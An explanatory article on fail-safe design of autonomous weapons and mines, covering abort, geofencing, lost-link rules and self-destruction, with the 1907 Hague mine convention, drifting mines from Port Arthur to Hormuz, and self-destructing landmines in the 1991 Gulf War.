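# Fail-safe design of autonomous weapons: recall, abort, geofencing and self-destruction

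## What makes a weapon fail-safe

Fail-safe design means building a weapon so that a fault or loss of radio contact leads to the least harmful state available. It matters most for weapons that keep acting after a person has released them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Autonomy in this sense doesn't require a sophisticated computer, since a sea mine that explodes under any passing ship is autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that a human has selected.

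*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a 2017 survey that found 49 autonomous weapon systems, including air-defence batteries and some airborne weapons that seek out radars. People supervised almost all such weapons in real time, and the great majority stayed in one place. Both safeguards are weaker for a weapon that flies away from its crew, so its designers have to build limits into the weapon itself to avoid unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the operator did not mean to attack.

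### One munition, from launch to impact

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that circles over an area until it attacks or its time runs out. Israel's Harpy is an early example. Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes it as a single-use weapon that searches for radars for more than two and a half hours and dives on one when it finds it. Its operators may have no way to recall a Harpy already in the air. More recent designs often carry a camera and a radio link, and Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, report that most loitering munitions are intended for use under human supervision. Suppose one of these has a full set of safeguards. (The munition is imaginary and its numbers are round ones.)

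Before launch, the crew enters a search area, a target type, a 60-minute time limit and a rule for what the munition should do if it loses radio contact. The warhead stays unarmed until the munition has sensed the launch and flown clear of the crew.

While the munition is over the search area, its autopilot continually compares its position with a geofence, a software boundary that a system must not leave or must not enter. If wind or a navigation fault carries the munition across the boundary, the software ends the mission. A second routine monitors the radio or satellite connection to the operator. If that connection fails, which is called a lost link, a timer starts. The munition might climb to regain the signal, circle for a few minutes, then fly to a preset spot and come down.

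Once the operator approves an attack, the main safeguard is the abort, a command that cancels an attack already under way. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working link or physical control. A dive from 1,000 metres at 100 metres per second lasts ten seconds. If the camera's picture arrives half a second late, the operator takes three seconds to recognise a school bus, and the command takes another half second to travel back, the munition is 600 metres from impact when it receives the command. It can probably still pull out. But Boulanin and colleagues put the delay between a decision and its execution at anything from milliseconds to minutes, and a ten-second delay would leave no time to abort this attack.

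After an abort, the munition is still airborne, armed and low on energy, so a further step is needed. If the design allows it, the next step can be a recall, in which a command, or the absence of one, brings the weapon or its carrier back. Otherwise, the operator can send a command destruct, a transmitted order that destroys the weapon in flight.

If the hour passes without an attack, the munition is meant to destroy or disable itself. In self-destruction, a built-in mechanism blows the munition up after a set time or event. In self-neutralization, a built-in mechanism makes it inoperable without destroying it. In self-deactivation, it becomes inoperable because it has irreversibly used up a part it needs, usually the battery. The rules for landmines set numerical standards for these mechanisms. A munition that has neither worked as intended nor destroyed itself is left on the ground as a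 dud, which may still explode.

These safeguards have five kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | What it sets off | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Time limit, timed self-destruction, self-deactivation | A timer, or simply a battery that runs down |
| Position | Geofence | A true position, usually from satellites |
| Link | Lost-link behaviour | A sensible rule for how long a silence counts as a loss |
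| Command | Abort, recall, command destruct | The link, a person who has noticed the trouble, and enough time |
| Internal fault | Mission cancelled, self-neutralization or self-destruction | A sensor that detects the fault, and enough healthy machinery to act on it |

The right-hand column matters most because it shows which mechanisms share a dependency. An abort and a command destruct both depend on the same radio, so losing it disables both. A geofence and a flight back to a preset landing spot both depend on the same satellite receiver. The timer needs nothing from outside the weapon, so it is the hardest of the five for an opponent to interfere with. It is also the crudest, because it acts at the set time regardless of what is underneath the munition.

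### The missing safe state

A safe state is the condition a system should enter when nobody can trust it to continue. In railway signalling, the obvious safe state is a red signal. In the classic design, a weak electric current runs through the rails and holds up a relay, and the signal can show green only while the relay is up. A train's wheels short-circuit the current, so the relay drops under its own weight and the signal turns red. A broken rail, a cut wire or a dead battery has the same effect. The engineers did not need to foresee which fault would occur, because nearly all faults turn the signal red and a stopped train is fairly harmless, with exceptions such as a fire in a tunnel.

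A nuclear reactor is harder to make fail-safe. Scharre recounts the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where an automatic safeguard dropped control rods into the core and stopped the chain reaction, as designed. The core kept producing heat, so shutting the reactor down made it safe only as long as the pumps and valves kept cooling water flowing.

An armed munition in flight is harder still, because it cannot stop and wait, and no way of ending the flight is safe everywhere. Self-destruction is fine over open sea, but over a town it scatters fragments on the people below. Disarming the warhead and letting the munition fall may also hurt people below, and it leaves explosive that a child could find and a weapon that the enemy could study. Flying home brings a possibly faulty munition back to the crew. In the last second of a dive at a target the operator chose and still wants to hit, continuing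 may well be the least harmful option.

The safe action can depend on the immediate surroundings, as in a case from the Kosovo air campaign that Scharre retells from another author. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was using a bomb's nose camera to steer it towards what they had been told was a radar. Twelve seconds from impact, the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer turned the bomb into an empty field several hundred metres away. To do the same, a preset rule would have needed a map showing the field and a way to recognise that the target was wrong.

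Designers therefore choose in advance a state that is tolerable most of the time, or they let the state vary with the phase of flight, which requires more software. Boulanin and colleagues list the usual choices when a weapon malfunctions or passes its limits of time and area: stop, self-destruct, or return to a specific area. Scharre distinguishes three policies for lost links. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that a human approved beforehand and does not use lethal force to protect itself. A "fail-dangerous" one may also shoot back in limited self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets that nobody has approved. Scharre's definition of "fail-safe" is looser than the engineering one. It includes a cruise missile that loses contact and flies on to its assigned target, even if the target building has since become a school.

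### The two errors

Any safeguard can go wrong in two ways. It can fail to stop the weapon when it should, which can kill bystanders or friendly troops. It can also stop the weapon needlessly, which wastes the weapon and may leave the soldiers relying on it exposed.

A safeguard can act too late or end a mission needlessly, and because it acts on imperfect evidence, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. One example is a lost-link timer, which ends the mission when the radio link has been down for a set time. A munition flying at 50 metres per second with a five-minute timer covers 15 kilometres before the safeguard acts. A ten-second timer cuts the distance to 500 metres, but then any ridge that blocks the radio for eleven seconds ends the mission. No setting avoids both problems. Better information can reduce both errors, for example from a second radio path that distinguishes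 a brief blockage from a dead link, but for a given set of sensors the designer has to choose how much of each error to accept.

Adding safeguards involves the same trade-off. Suppose a weapon has five independent safeguards, each of which can stop it alone and trips wrongly on one flight in 50. Nearly one flight in ten will then end in a needless stop. The designer can require two safeguards to agree before the weapon stops, which reduces needless stops but makes the weapon more likely to continue when it should stop.

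Armed forces don't weigh the two errors neutrally. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points to nuclear launch systems, which are a compromise between keeping the arsenal safe and keeping it ready to fire at short notice. The study predicts the same dilemma with autonomous weapons. A commander who wants surprise might order radio silence and so give up the means of shutting a weapon down.

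### Stacked safeguards and the faults they share

The standard answer to an unreliable safeguard is a second one. If the first fails in 1 weapon out of 10 and the second in 1 out of 100, and the two failures have nothing to do with each other, then both fail in

1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000.

Multiplying the two failure rates gives ten weapons out of 10,000 on which both safeguards fail, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several safeguards at once, such as a failed power supply that they share or a wrong setting that the crew enters for both. If 1 weapon in 200 has such a fault, both safeguards fail on 50 of the 10,000 for that reason alone, five times the original estimate. Weapons on which the two safeguards happen to fail separately bring the total to between 55 and 60, depending on whether the quoted failure rates already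 include the shared fault.

On paper, adding a third safeguard that fails 1 time in 10 should reduce the number of weapons that get through to one. In practice, at least 50 still get through if it shares a power supply with the other two, compared with about six if it shares nothing with them. A mediocre safeguard of a different kind can therefore be worth more than an excellent one on the same power supply, which is a fair argument for using batteries that go flat as a safeguard.

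It is hard to find out how common the shared fault is. Testing each safeguard on its own will not reveal it, and testing a small number of complete weapons can easily miss it. If 1 weapon in 200 has the fault, 100 test firings will miss it about 60 percent of the time.

Scharre gives two examples of this pattern, which he calls "common-mode failure" or something close to it. The Fukushima Daiichi plant had protection against earthquakes, power cuts and floods. In 2011 one earthquake cut the mains supply and raised waves of more than 40 feet, which went over the 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. In the second example, the computers on eight American F-22 fighters shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The eight sets of computers provided no redundancy because they all had the same software error.

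### Jamming and spoofing

An enemy can deliberately produce a common-cause failure by jamming, which means transmitting enough noise on a radio link's frequency that the receiver can no longer pick out the message. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so in open air a jammer ten times nearer than the genuine transmitter needs only a hundredth of the power to arrive equally strong. Satellite navigation is especially exposed because its signals come from some 20,000 kilometres away. Militaries have links that resist jamming, but Scharre notes that they have limited range and carry limited data, so the operator might get a still image instead of video. Jamming a weapon's communications link disables abort, recall and command destruct together, and the weapon then follows its lost-link rule. Jamming therefore protects the enemy from the weapon if the rule is to stop, but prevents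 the operator from intervening in the attack if the rule is to carry on.

Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as true. A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, so a convincing set of false signals can make it calculate the wrong position. Jamming leaves a gap in the signal that the weapon can detect, but after a successful spoof the geofence keeps operating around the wrong place and the weapon reports no fault. Codes that prove where a signal came from help, as does checking the position against onboard instruments that measure the weapon's motion. A pilot whose instruments showed the wrong country might notice the error by looking outside. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, writing as an autonomy analyst for the American Joint Staff, sees the underlying weakness as a lack of common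 sense, because a machine has no general frame of reference for noticing that its data are absurd.

### How much damage before someone can correct it?

Scharre focuses on damage potential, the harm a malfunctioning weapon could do before a human is able to correct it. Most arguments about autonomous weapons instead concern how often they would pick the wrong target. Damage potential grows with the power of the warhead, the number of shots on board, the speed of the engagements, the reach of the weapon, and the time between the first error and the correction.

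He makes the case with four anti-radar weapons that could all carry the same seeker and targeting software, and so make the same error, but could do very different amounts of damage. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew already intends to hit. It can mistake a civilian transmitter for a radar only if the transmitter lies in its narrow field of view during that short flight. The Harpy, with the same flaw, searches a wide area for over thirty times as long, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, though it can strike only once. The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that return to base. One needs human approval before each shot, so a person who sees the first mistake can prevent the second. The other needs no approval and can repeat the mistake until it runs out of missiles.

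He then extends the argument from one weapon to the fleet. Human soldiers make plenty of mistakes, but thousands of them rarely make the same one at the same moment, as identical weapons with identical software can. A low error rate per weapon could therefore still produce what he calls mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

The argument seems right as far as it goes, but Scharre's emphasis on the human operator somewhat hides the fact that a time limit and a geofence can do part of the operator's job without a radio. HARM is the safer munition, even though nobody supervises it in flight, because it flies only briefly and over a narrow area.

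The argument is weaker on the human who steps in, where Scharre's own evidence is mixed. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile. The operator accepted the classification and approved the shot that killed the crew. Commanders then kept Patriots on standby. Nine days after the first incident, a false missile track appeared, and an operator switched a battery to "ready" without realising that it was in automatic mode. It fired a missile that killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. These were 2 of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that war. Scharre replies that people regained control quickly each time, and that a Patriot nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft. This is plausible but untested. The record supports only the modest claim that a supervisor may limit a series of errors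 without preventing the first. Even that requires someone to be paying attention, and Boulanin and colleagues quote a Patriot commander who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Can the accidents be designed out?

UNIDIR's 2016 study rests on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". According to the theory, small faults will sooner or later combine into a serious accident in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complex here means that parts interact in ways the operators cannot see, and tightly coupled means that there is no slack between parts, so trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. UNIDIR expects many autonomous weapons to have both properties and to face an enemy who is looking for faults that combine in this way.

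The study is unusually critical of adding more safeguards, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest, and it can tempt operators into taking more risk. The first danger was evident at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve, itself a safety device, opened correctly to release pressure but then stuck open, and a third of the water in the core escaped through it. A self-destruct charge clearly carries a similar risk. UNIDIR considers fail-safes for autonomous weapons in general vital to explore but suspects they may be "a pipe dream".

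A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that a well-run organisation can operate dangerous technology with very few accidents. The best example in Scharre is the American submarine service. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy began a strict certification programme covering design, materials and testing. Over the next forty years it lost one submarine, the *Scorpion*, which was not certified. Scharre doubts that every armed force could keep up such discipline for every autonomous weapon, and he is probably right, but the submarine record shows that even if accidents are inevitable, they can be very rare.

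The main limit of UNIDIR's argument is that it predicts accidents but gives no rate. Whether a given rate is tolerable depends on the number of encounters. At one error in 10,000 encounters with friendly aircraft, a million encounters would produce a hundred errors, and the official inquiry into the Patriot put the possible encounters in that war in the millions. The argument also applies more strongly to some safeguards than to others. A battery that runs flat interacts with almost nothing, so normal accident theory gives little reason to object to it. Software that checks the link, the position and the phase of flight, and then chooses among several safe states, is the kind of complex system Perrow had in mind, but it is also the design that promises to stop a munition in the right place.

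## Sea mines and torpedoes under the 1907 Hague Convention

The *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines* (1907) was an early attempt to make fail-safe design a legal duty. It covered torpedoes and automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them and need no operator. It called for simple mechanical safeguards, which normal accident theory gives little reason to distrust, but loose mines were still hitting ships in the early 1960s.

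### The mines off Port Arthur

In their war of 1904–05, Russia and Japan fought over Port Arthur, a Russian naval base on the Chinese coast. Their navies laid some 3,000 to 5,000 mines in and around its entrance, according to a US Navy memorandum attached to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires* (1906). The mines floated on chains anchored to the seabed. In time the chains rusted or chafed through, especially in winter storms, and the mines drifted across the Yellow Sea.

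Ships reported 100 to 150 drifting mines to harbour masters on the China coast, which the memorandum treats as a small fraction of the total. It lists 19 ships that drifting mines destroyed between 1904 and 1906, 12 of which belonged to neutral countries. In September 1905 an American squadron passed the Shantung Promontory safely. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course struck a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. According to *The Peace Conference* (1907), a report in The Press of New Zealand, China, a neutral, told the Hague conference that mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors during the war.

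The American government did not want to ban mines, which were a cheap way to defend its harbours. It argued instead that a country at war should keep reasonable control over where a mine is dangerous and for how long.

### What the Convention demanded

Article 1 required an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour of its layer losing control of it, an anchored mine as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo once it had missed.

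The one-hour rule works like a lost-link timer, because the hour starts when control of the mine ends. Chatham House, a London policy institute, summarises the limit as an hour from laying, which is stricter than the text. The treaty does not define control, so a navy could argue that it still controlled any mine it was watching. Truman Newberry, the acting US Secretary of the Navy, had wanted to ban unanchored contact mines altogether because he expected disagreement about any "limited time". He thought that any limit should be no longer than the run of a torpedo, which took minutes. In a two-knot current, a mine drifts 3.7 kilometres in an hour.

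Newberry wrote that anchored mines that become harmless when adrift "certainly can be made". He admitted that the US Navy's own anchored mine did not yet meet this standard, but thought it would be easy to alter. He also considered a fleet that flees into a harbour and has to mine the channel behind it in a hurry, perhaps with whatever mines it has. He argued that even then, a navy has no right to protect itself in a way that would probably harm neutrals.

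Other articles of the treaty considerably weakened Article 1's requirements. Article 6 required countries that did not yet have compliant mines only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline or progress reports. For anchored mines that stayed at their moorings, countries at war had only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time, which the treaty did not specify. Under Article 7, the Convention applied only if every country in a war had joined it.

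Britain, Germany and the United States ratified the *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907) in 1909. Russia does not appear in the list of parties, and its absence meant that the rules did not strictly bind anyone in the First World War. Iran and Türkiye signed, but the list shows no ratification by either. The Ottoman delegation also would not promise to convert its mines, saying that it could not commit itself to improvements "not yet universally known".

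### How the mechanisms worked

A moored mine is buoyant, so it constantly pulls upwards on its cable. The classic safeguard relies on this pull and, like the railway relay, makes the mine safe if the force is lost. The cable tugs on a spring-loaded rod in the base of the mine, which keeps the spring compressed and a contact in the firing circuit closed. If the cable breaks, the spring pushes the rod back and the contact opens, so a ship that then bumps into the mine does not set it off.

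This switch works well if the cable breaks near the mine. In an invented example, a mine pulls upwards with a force of 100 kilograms, its chain weighs 80 kilograms in water, and the contact opens when the pull drops below 50. If the chain breaks at the top, the pull drops to zero and the mine is disarmed. If it breaks at the bottom, the mine rises with the whole chain hanging from it, the pull falls only to 80, and the mine drifts away live. The weight of a trailing chain also held such mines out of sight below the surface, as the Port Arthur memorandum noted, so the mines most likely to stay live were the hardest to see.

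Raising the threshold to 90 kilograms would disarm the mine in this case, but swell varies the pull on an intact cable, so more moored mines would also disarm themselves. The designer could let the contact close again when the pull returns, but a drifting mine could then re-arm itself if its trailing chain snagged on the seabed.

Salt water is probably a bigger problem than the setting. A railway relay moves whenever a train passes, so people soon notice if it sticks. The switch in a mine may have to move only once, after years underwater, and nobody can test it in the meantime. Rust can hold the rod in the armed position, and so can a manufacturing defect such as a badly machined fitting or a weak spring. If the mine's chain has rusted through, the mine itself is probably badly rusted too. This is a common-cause failure, because the same corrosion can set the mine adrift and disable the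 switch meant to disarm it.

An unanchored mine has no cable to pull on a switch, so it needs a timing device. A plug that dissolves in seawater, or a valve on a clockwork timer, can let water into the case until the mine sinks. Cold water makes the plug dissolve more slowly, and dirt can block the hole. The sunken mine's explosive may still be live, which is no danger to a ship passing overhead but could kill the crew of a trawler that hauls it up.

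Torpedoes of the period ran on compressed air and grew lighter as they used it up, so one that missed could end its run afloat with a live warhead. A valve that opened at the end of the run prevented this by flooding the hull.

Following Article 1 put a navy at a military disadvantage because it made the navy's own minefields easier to clear. Minesweepers dragged a wire through the water to cut mooring cables, and a mine that went dead when cut loose was much less dangerous to the sweeper.

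### Mines adrift in two world wars

German submarines laid moored contact mines along the English coast throughout the First World War. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925) adds that drifting mines turned up occasionally. *The Floating Death*, a newspaper article from just after the war, claimed that Germany had totally neglected the Hague precautions, whereas Allied mines that broke loose "became, or were designed to become innocuous". The words "designed to become" leave open the possibility that some Allied mines stayed dangerous.

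Allied mines broke loose, and VLIZ, the Flanders Marine Institute, reports that hundreds of British Mark III mines washed up on nearby beaches. When a ship touched the two arms on top of a Mark III, they turned and set off the firing mechanism. The institute considers the design not very successful.

Such counts show how often moorings failed, but they are weaker evidence against the disarming switch than they look, because a mine whose switch worked also floats ashore. It may look the same as a live one from the outside, so people on the coast had to assume that any mine was live. In 1917 the Dutch army asked for volunteers among artillery and engineer officers to dismantle the mines that were washing up on the South Holland islands. *De Eerste Wereldoorlog door Nederlandse ogen* (Kammelar, Sicking and Wielinga, 2007) reprints an account by one of the volunteers, J.J.L. van Zuylen, as an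 example of how amateurish the work was.

Ships that struck mines are better evidence, because a mine that explodes was live. The Cultural Heritage Agency of the Netherlands counts 148 ships hit by loose floating mines between May 1940 and August 1962, a period that includes 17 years of peacetime.

The American mines laid off North Vietnam in 1972 did much better. When the US Navy came to clear them the following year, most had already made themselves safe, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. Navies call this self-sterilization. It happens after a set time whether or not the mine has broken loose, so the mine doesn't need a switch to detect whether it is adrift. The minefield also expires on a date chosen in advance, even if the war is still going on.

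### Torpedoes that circled back

Article 1 protected ships that might meet a torpedo after it had missed, but it did not protect the crew that fired it if the torpedo circled back. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired its last torpedo at a damaged Japanese transport in the Formosa Strait. The torpedo broke the surface, curved left and kept turning until it hit the *Tang* near the stern. Seventy-eight men died and nine survived. The *Tullibee* had probably sunk the same way that March, north of the Palau Islands, although the evidence is weaker because it comes from one survivor, who felt an explosion shortly after the submarine had fired.

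A valve that floods the torpedo at the end of its run does not protect the vessel that fired it from a circular run, because the torpedo is still running when it comes back. Designers later added anti-circular-run devices, which limit the torpedo's heading much as a geofence limits position. These devices compare the heading with the launch course and, if the torpedo has turned too far, stop the motor or prevent the warhead from detonating.

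The device needs its own way of measuring heading. If it relies on the gyroscope that steers the torpedo, one fault could send the torpedo in a circle and prevent the device from detecting the turn. The turn limit is also hard to set for a homing torpedo, which may need to turn sharply to follow its target.

### The Black Sea and the Strait of Hormuz

In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, drifting mines appeared off Türkiye and Romania. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which is a party to the Convention, blamed each other. That September a drifting mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper sent to dispose of it, so at least one of these mines had not become harmless when it broke loose.

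The mines in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 were more modern. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and Iran closed the strait to most shipping in response. In March, CBS News' *Amid Iran talks, Strait of Hormuz dotted with about a dozen Iranian mines* quoted American officials who put the number at a dozen or more, while another official put it slightly lower. The officials identified two Iranian types, the moored Maham 3 and the Maham 7, which rests on the seabed. Both detect ships with magnetic and acoustic sensors. The Maham 3 also has an electronic timer that controls when it is active. Such a timer could make a mine expire after a week, but only if the crew that lays it sets it to do so.

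Some of these mines may have gone adrift. In April, American officials said that Iran might not have recorded where it put all of them and that some might have moved, according to a Guardian report summarised in The Indian Express' *Iran ‘unable to locate’ some mines in Strait of Hormuz*. The Pentagon then said that Iran had laid more on 23 April, CBS News reported in *To avoid risk of mines, Navy directs ships on path* (2026). In late August, the American commander in the region announced that his forces had cleared the recognised shipping lanes. They had swept more than 200 mine-like objects from the main lane, but only 11 were real mines and few of those were properly deployed, according to an Axios report relayed in Vestnik Kavkaza's *US finds just 11 mines in Hormuz*.

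These figures come from one side in the war, and the other side's account is very different. *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reports that by November Iran's Revolutionary Guards were claiming daily that ships had hit mines, which naval experts doubted. Iran has an obvious motive to exaggerate, because even the threat of a minefield can stop commercial ships, as Jon Pentreath, a retired British rear admiral, observed in a quote in Deccan Herald's *Strait of Hormuz mines*. A country that wants this effect has little reason to fit a safeguard, and even less to tell shipowners about it.

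### Did the law, the engineering or the inspection fail?

The first failure was legal. Article 7 made the Convention inapplicable in the next war, and Article 6 would have excused a navy that was slow to comply even if the treaty had applied. The parties had promised to reopen the question in 1916, but by then the main naval powers were fighting each other. The wording is also dated. *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) points out that on a strict reading the treaty covers only automatic contact mines, which excludes both of the Iranian types. It also finds a wider principle in the treaty and in customary law that countries at war must keep some control over their mines or be able to make them safe if they lose it. That principle fits the Gulf better than Article 1 does, but it is vaguer and sets no numerical requirement for designers.

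The disarming switches were imperfect but worth having. If 1,000 mines break loose and the switch works on 95 percent of them, 50 live mines are adrift instead of 1,000. The North Vietnamese case suggests that a navy with a good mechanism and a reason to use it can get most of its mines to shut down. The US Navy's reason may have been partly selfish, since it had to clear the mines itself.

No inspections took place under the Convention, which gave nobody the right to examine another country's mines and specified no test. A live mine on a beach might have left the factory without a switch, with a bad one, or with a good one that later rusted solid. Only someone who takes the mine apart can tell a breach of the treaty from an engineering fault, and by then it may be impossible to establish whose mine it was. The State Department had already pointed out the difficulty of identifying a mine's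 owner in 1906, when it argued that holding the minelayer liable for damage would not solve the problem.

Article 1 also required every mine to become harmless, with no allowance for failures. No real mechanism meets that standard, so an accuser could always find a mine that had failed, and a navy could not prove that it had complied. The later rules for landmines state how often a self-destruct mechanism may fail, which gives inspectors a failure rate to measure.

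## Self-destructing landmines and the 1991 Gulf War

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing landmines in the 1991 Gulf War, five years before governments agreed on a maximum failure rate for such mines. The Pentagon claimed that one in 10,000 would fail to self-destruct, which should have left about a dozen on the ground. A contractor clearing one-seventh of Kuwait reported finding 1,977. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives both the Pentagon's failure rate and the contractor's count.

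### From launch to the end of the countdown

Soldiers can lay mines by hand, but the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe this as laborious and slow. Bombs, artillery shells and other dispensers can release scatterable mines, which usually lie on the surface. Nearly all the scatterable mines used in 1991 came from the Gator, a cluster bomb that opens in the air. The Air Force version holds 72 antitank mines, which detect vehicles with a magnetic sensor, and 22 anti-personnel mines, which have tripwires. The anti-personnel mines are meant to deter enemy soldiers from clearing the antitank mines by hand.

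GAO quotes a US Army manual on how these mines work. To arm, a mine needs two signals at launch, usually a physical one, such as spin or acceleration, and an electronic one, so a knock in storage is not enough. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruct clock. A short delay then gives the mine time to come to rest and the aircraft time to leave. The delay is two minutes for the Gator's anti-personnel mine, according to a table from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). After the delay, the mine tests its own circuits. About 1 mine in 200 fails the test and blows up immediately, which removes some of the least reliable mines.

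A mine that passes the test stays active until something triggers it or its time runs out. Most American systems can be set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The mines self-destruct during the last fifth of the set period, so a four-hour mine can go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes, and a 15-day mine after 12 days. A four-hour barrier therefore thins out before the four hours are up, but troops who want to cross it still have to wait the full time.

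If the self-destruct mechanism fails, the remaining safeguard is self-deactivation. The mine's battery goes flat within 120 days, after which it can no longer fire.

### Why a flat battery helps

A shared part usually creates a risk of common-cause failure, but the battery in a scatterable mine is an exception because it powers the sensor and firing circuit as well as the self-destruct mechanism. If the battery is defective, the mine stays on the ground instead of destroying itself, but a person who catches the tripwire does not set it off. The railway circuit fails safely in a similar way, since a dead battery turns the signal red.

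An old-fashioned pressure mine gets its energy from a spring or the footstep itself, so it has no such weakness to exploit and can stay dangerous for years.

If the clock fails while the battery is healthy, the mine stays active until the battery runs down. A mine set for 4 hours might then stay active for 120 days, 720 times as long as intended. A smaller battery would shorten this period, but the battery also has to last through the 15-day setting with some margin, so a mine on the 4-hour setting has far more charge than it needs.

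A dead battery also leaves the explosive in place. Members of clearance teams in Kuwait told GAO that they had seen what they thought were Gator mines exploding more than a year after the war with no apparent trigger, and they suspected the desert heat. If they were right, heat could still detonate the mines long after their batteries should have died, even if the mines no longer worked as designed.

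### The standard of 1996

*Amended Protocol II* (1996) is a treaty on landmines and booby-traps that entered into force in December 1998. It has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. Its Technical Annex requires at least 90 percent of activated anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that at most 1 in 1,000 activated mines can still function as a mine after 120 days.

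If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them activate, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work as mines after 120. The American figures in GAO's report are much lower, but they don't agree with each other:

| Basis | Mines left after the self-destruct deadline, out of 10,000 | Still able to work as mines after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10 |
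| Pentagon's claimed reliability | 1 | Practically none |
| US Army manual | 200 to 500 | No figure |

According to the Army manual, 2 to 5 percent of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. That is 200 to 500 times the rate in the Pentagon's briefings, and soldiers were presumably safer relying on the manual's figure.

After 120 days, the danger to a passer-by comes from the 10 mines that still work. The other 990 look the same from the outside and still contain explosive, so a clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as live.

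The treaty's second limit applies to the two mechanisms in combination. If self-destruction only just meets the 10 percent limit, the battery has to disable at least 99 percent of the remaining mines. Faults that the two mechanisms share also count against the combined limit. The Pentagon claimed a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for self-destruction and less than 1 in 100,000 for self-deactivation. If the failures were independent, fewer than one mine in a billion would fail in both ways. The Pentagon tested nearly 67,000 mines, far too few to prove such a low rate.

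The treaty also improved on the 1907 Hague Convention, which had set no deadline for bringing older mines up to standard. A country that needed time could have up to nine years.

Some large gaps remain. The limits apply only to "activated" anti-personnel mines, so mines that land without arming do not count, even though they still have to be cleared. Scattered antitank mines, which made up about three-quarters of the American total in 1991, need an effective mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the treaty sets no failure rate for them. Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without either mechanism if they fence, mark and monitor the area. The treaty provides for annual reports and consultations between governments, but creates no inspectors to measure failure rates.

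### The mines left in Kuwait

The American armed services reported using 117,634 landmines in the war. All were self-destructing, and all but 864 were Gators. The count may be incomplete because many records were missing when GAO asked for them, and the Army was unsure whether it had laid two more minefields.

Kuwait hired Conventional Munitions Systems to clear about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber airbase. Its staff of more than 500 included about 150 retired American bomb-disposal experts. The company reported 1,977 American mines in this area alone, whereas the Pentagon's rate implies a dozen for the whole war.

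The Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable, and one discrepancy strongly supported that criticism. The contractor reported 746 duds of an artillery-fired antitank mine called RAAM, but American forces had recorded firing only 432. GAO could not establish whether the contractor had misidentified some of the duds or the forces had fired more mines than they recorded.

This objection weakens the evidence less than it seems to. Even without any of the artillery-fired mines, the count includes 1,046 Gators, about 90 times as many as the claimed failure rate predicts for all the Gators dropped in the war. The contractor had little reason to inflate the number, because Kuwait paid by the area cleared, not per item. The Pentagon's project manager for mines visited the operation and considered its records thorough and accurate. An Army study used the same data in 1996, and the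 Pentagon gave GAO no alternative count.

Part of the gap may come from mines that never armed. In tests of the Gator, 99 percent of the mines survived hitting the ground, but 3 percent of the surviving antitank mines and 5 percent of the surviving anti-personnel mines failed to arm. At those rates, the Gators dropped in 1991 would have left about 4,000 intact but unarmed mines across Kuwait and Iraq, more than enough to account for the 1,046. The Pentagon might then be roughly right about armed mines, and the contractor about the total on the ground. The contractor's count does not separate armed mines from unarmed ones, and the contractor's staff treated them all as hazardous.

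But the self-destruct mechanism also failed at times, at least in tests after the war. In a test of the Volcano, another scatterable system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. Of these, 24 had not armed, one went off late, and one was a dud that could still have exploded. One such dud is too few to give a reliable rate, but it is 18 times the number expected at the claimed rate. An Army study in 2000 put the dud rate of the RAAM mine at over 7 percent for short timers and over 10 percent for long ones. During Gator testing, an antitank mine failed to explode when triggered, then went off after someone picked it up and shook it.

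The desert probably made matters worse. Army manuals warn that these mines are less reliable on sand, slopes, snow and hard surfaces, and that 5 to 15 percent of them come to rest on their edges. The Pentagon's strong test results came from a proving ground. According to the Pentagon, all American mines since 1970 have used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design, so any weakness in it could affect the whole stockpile.

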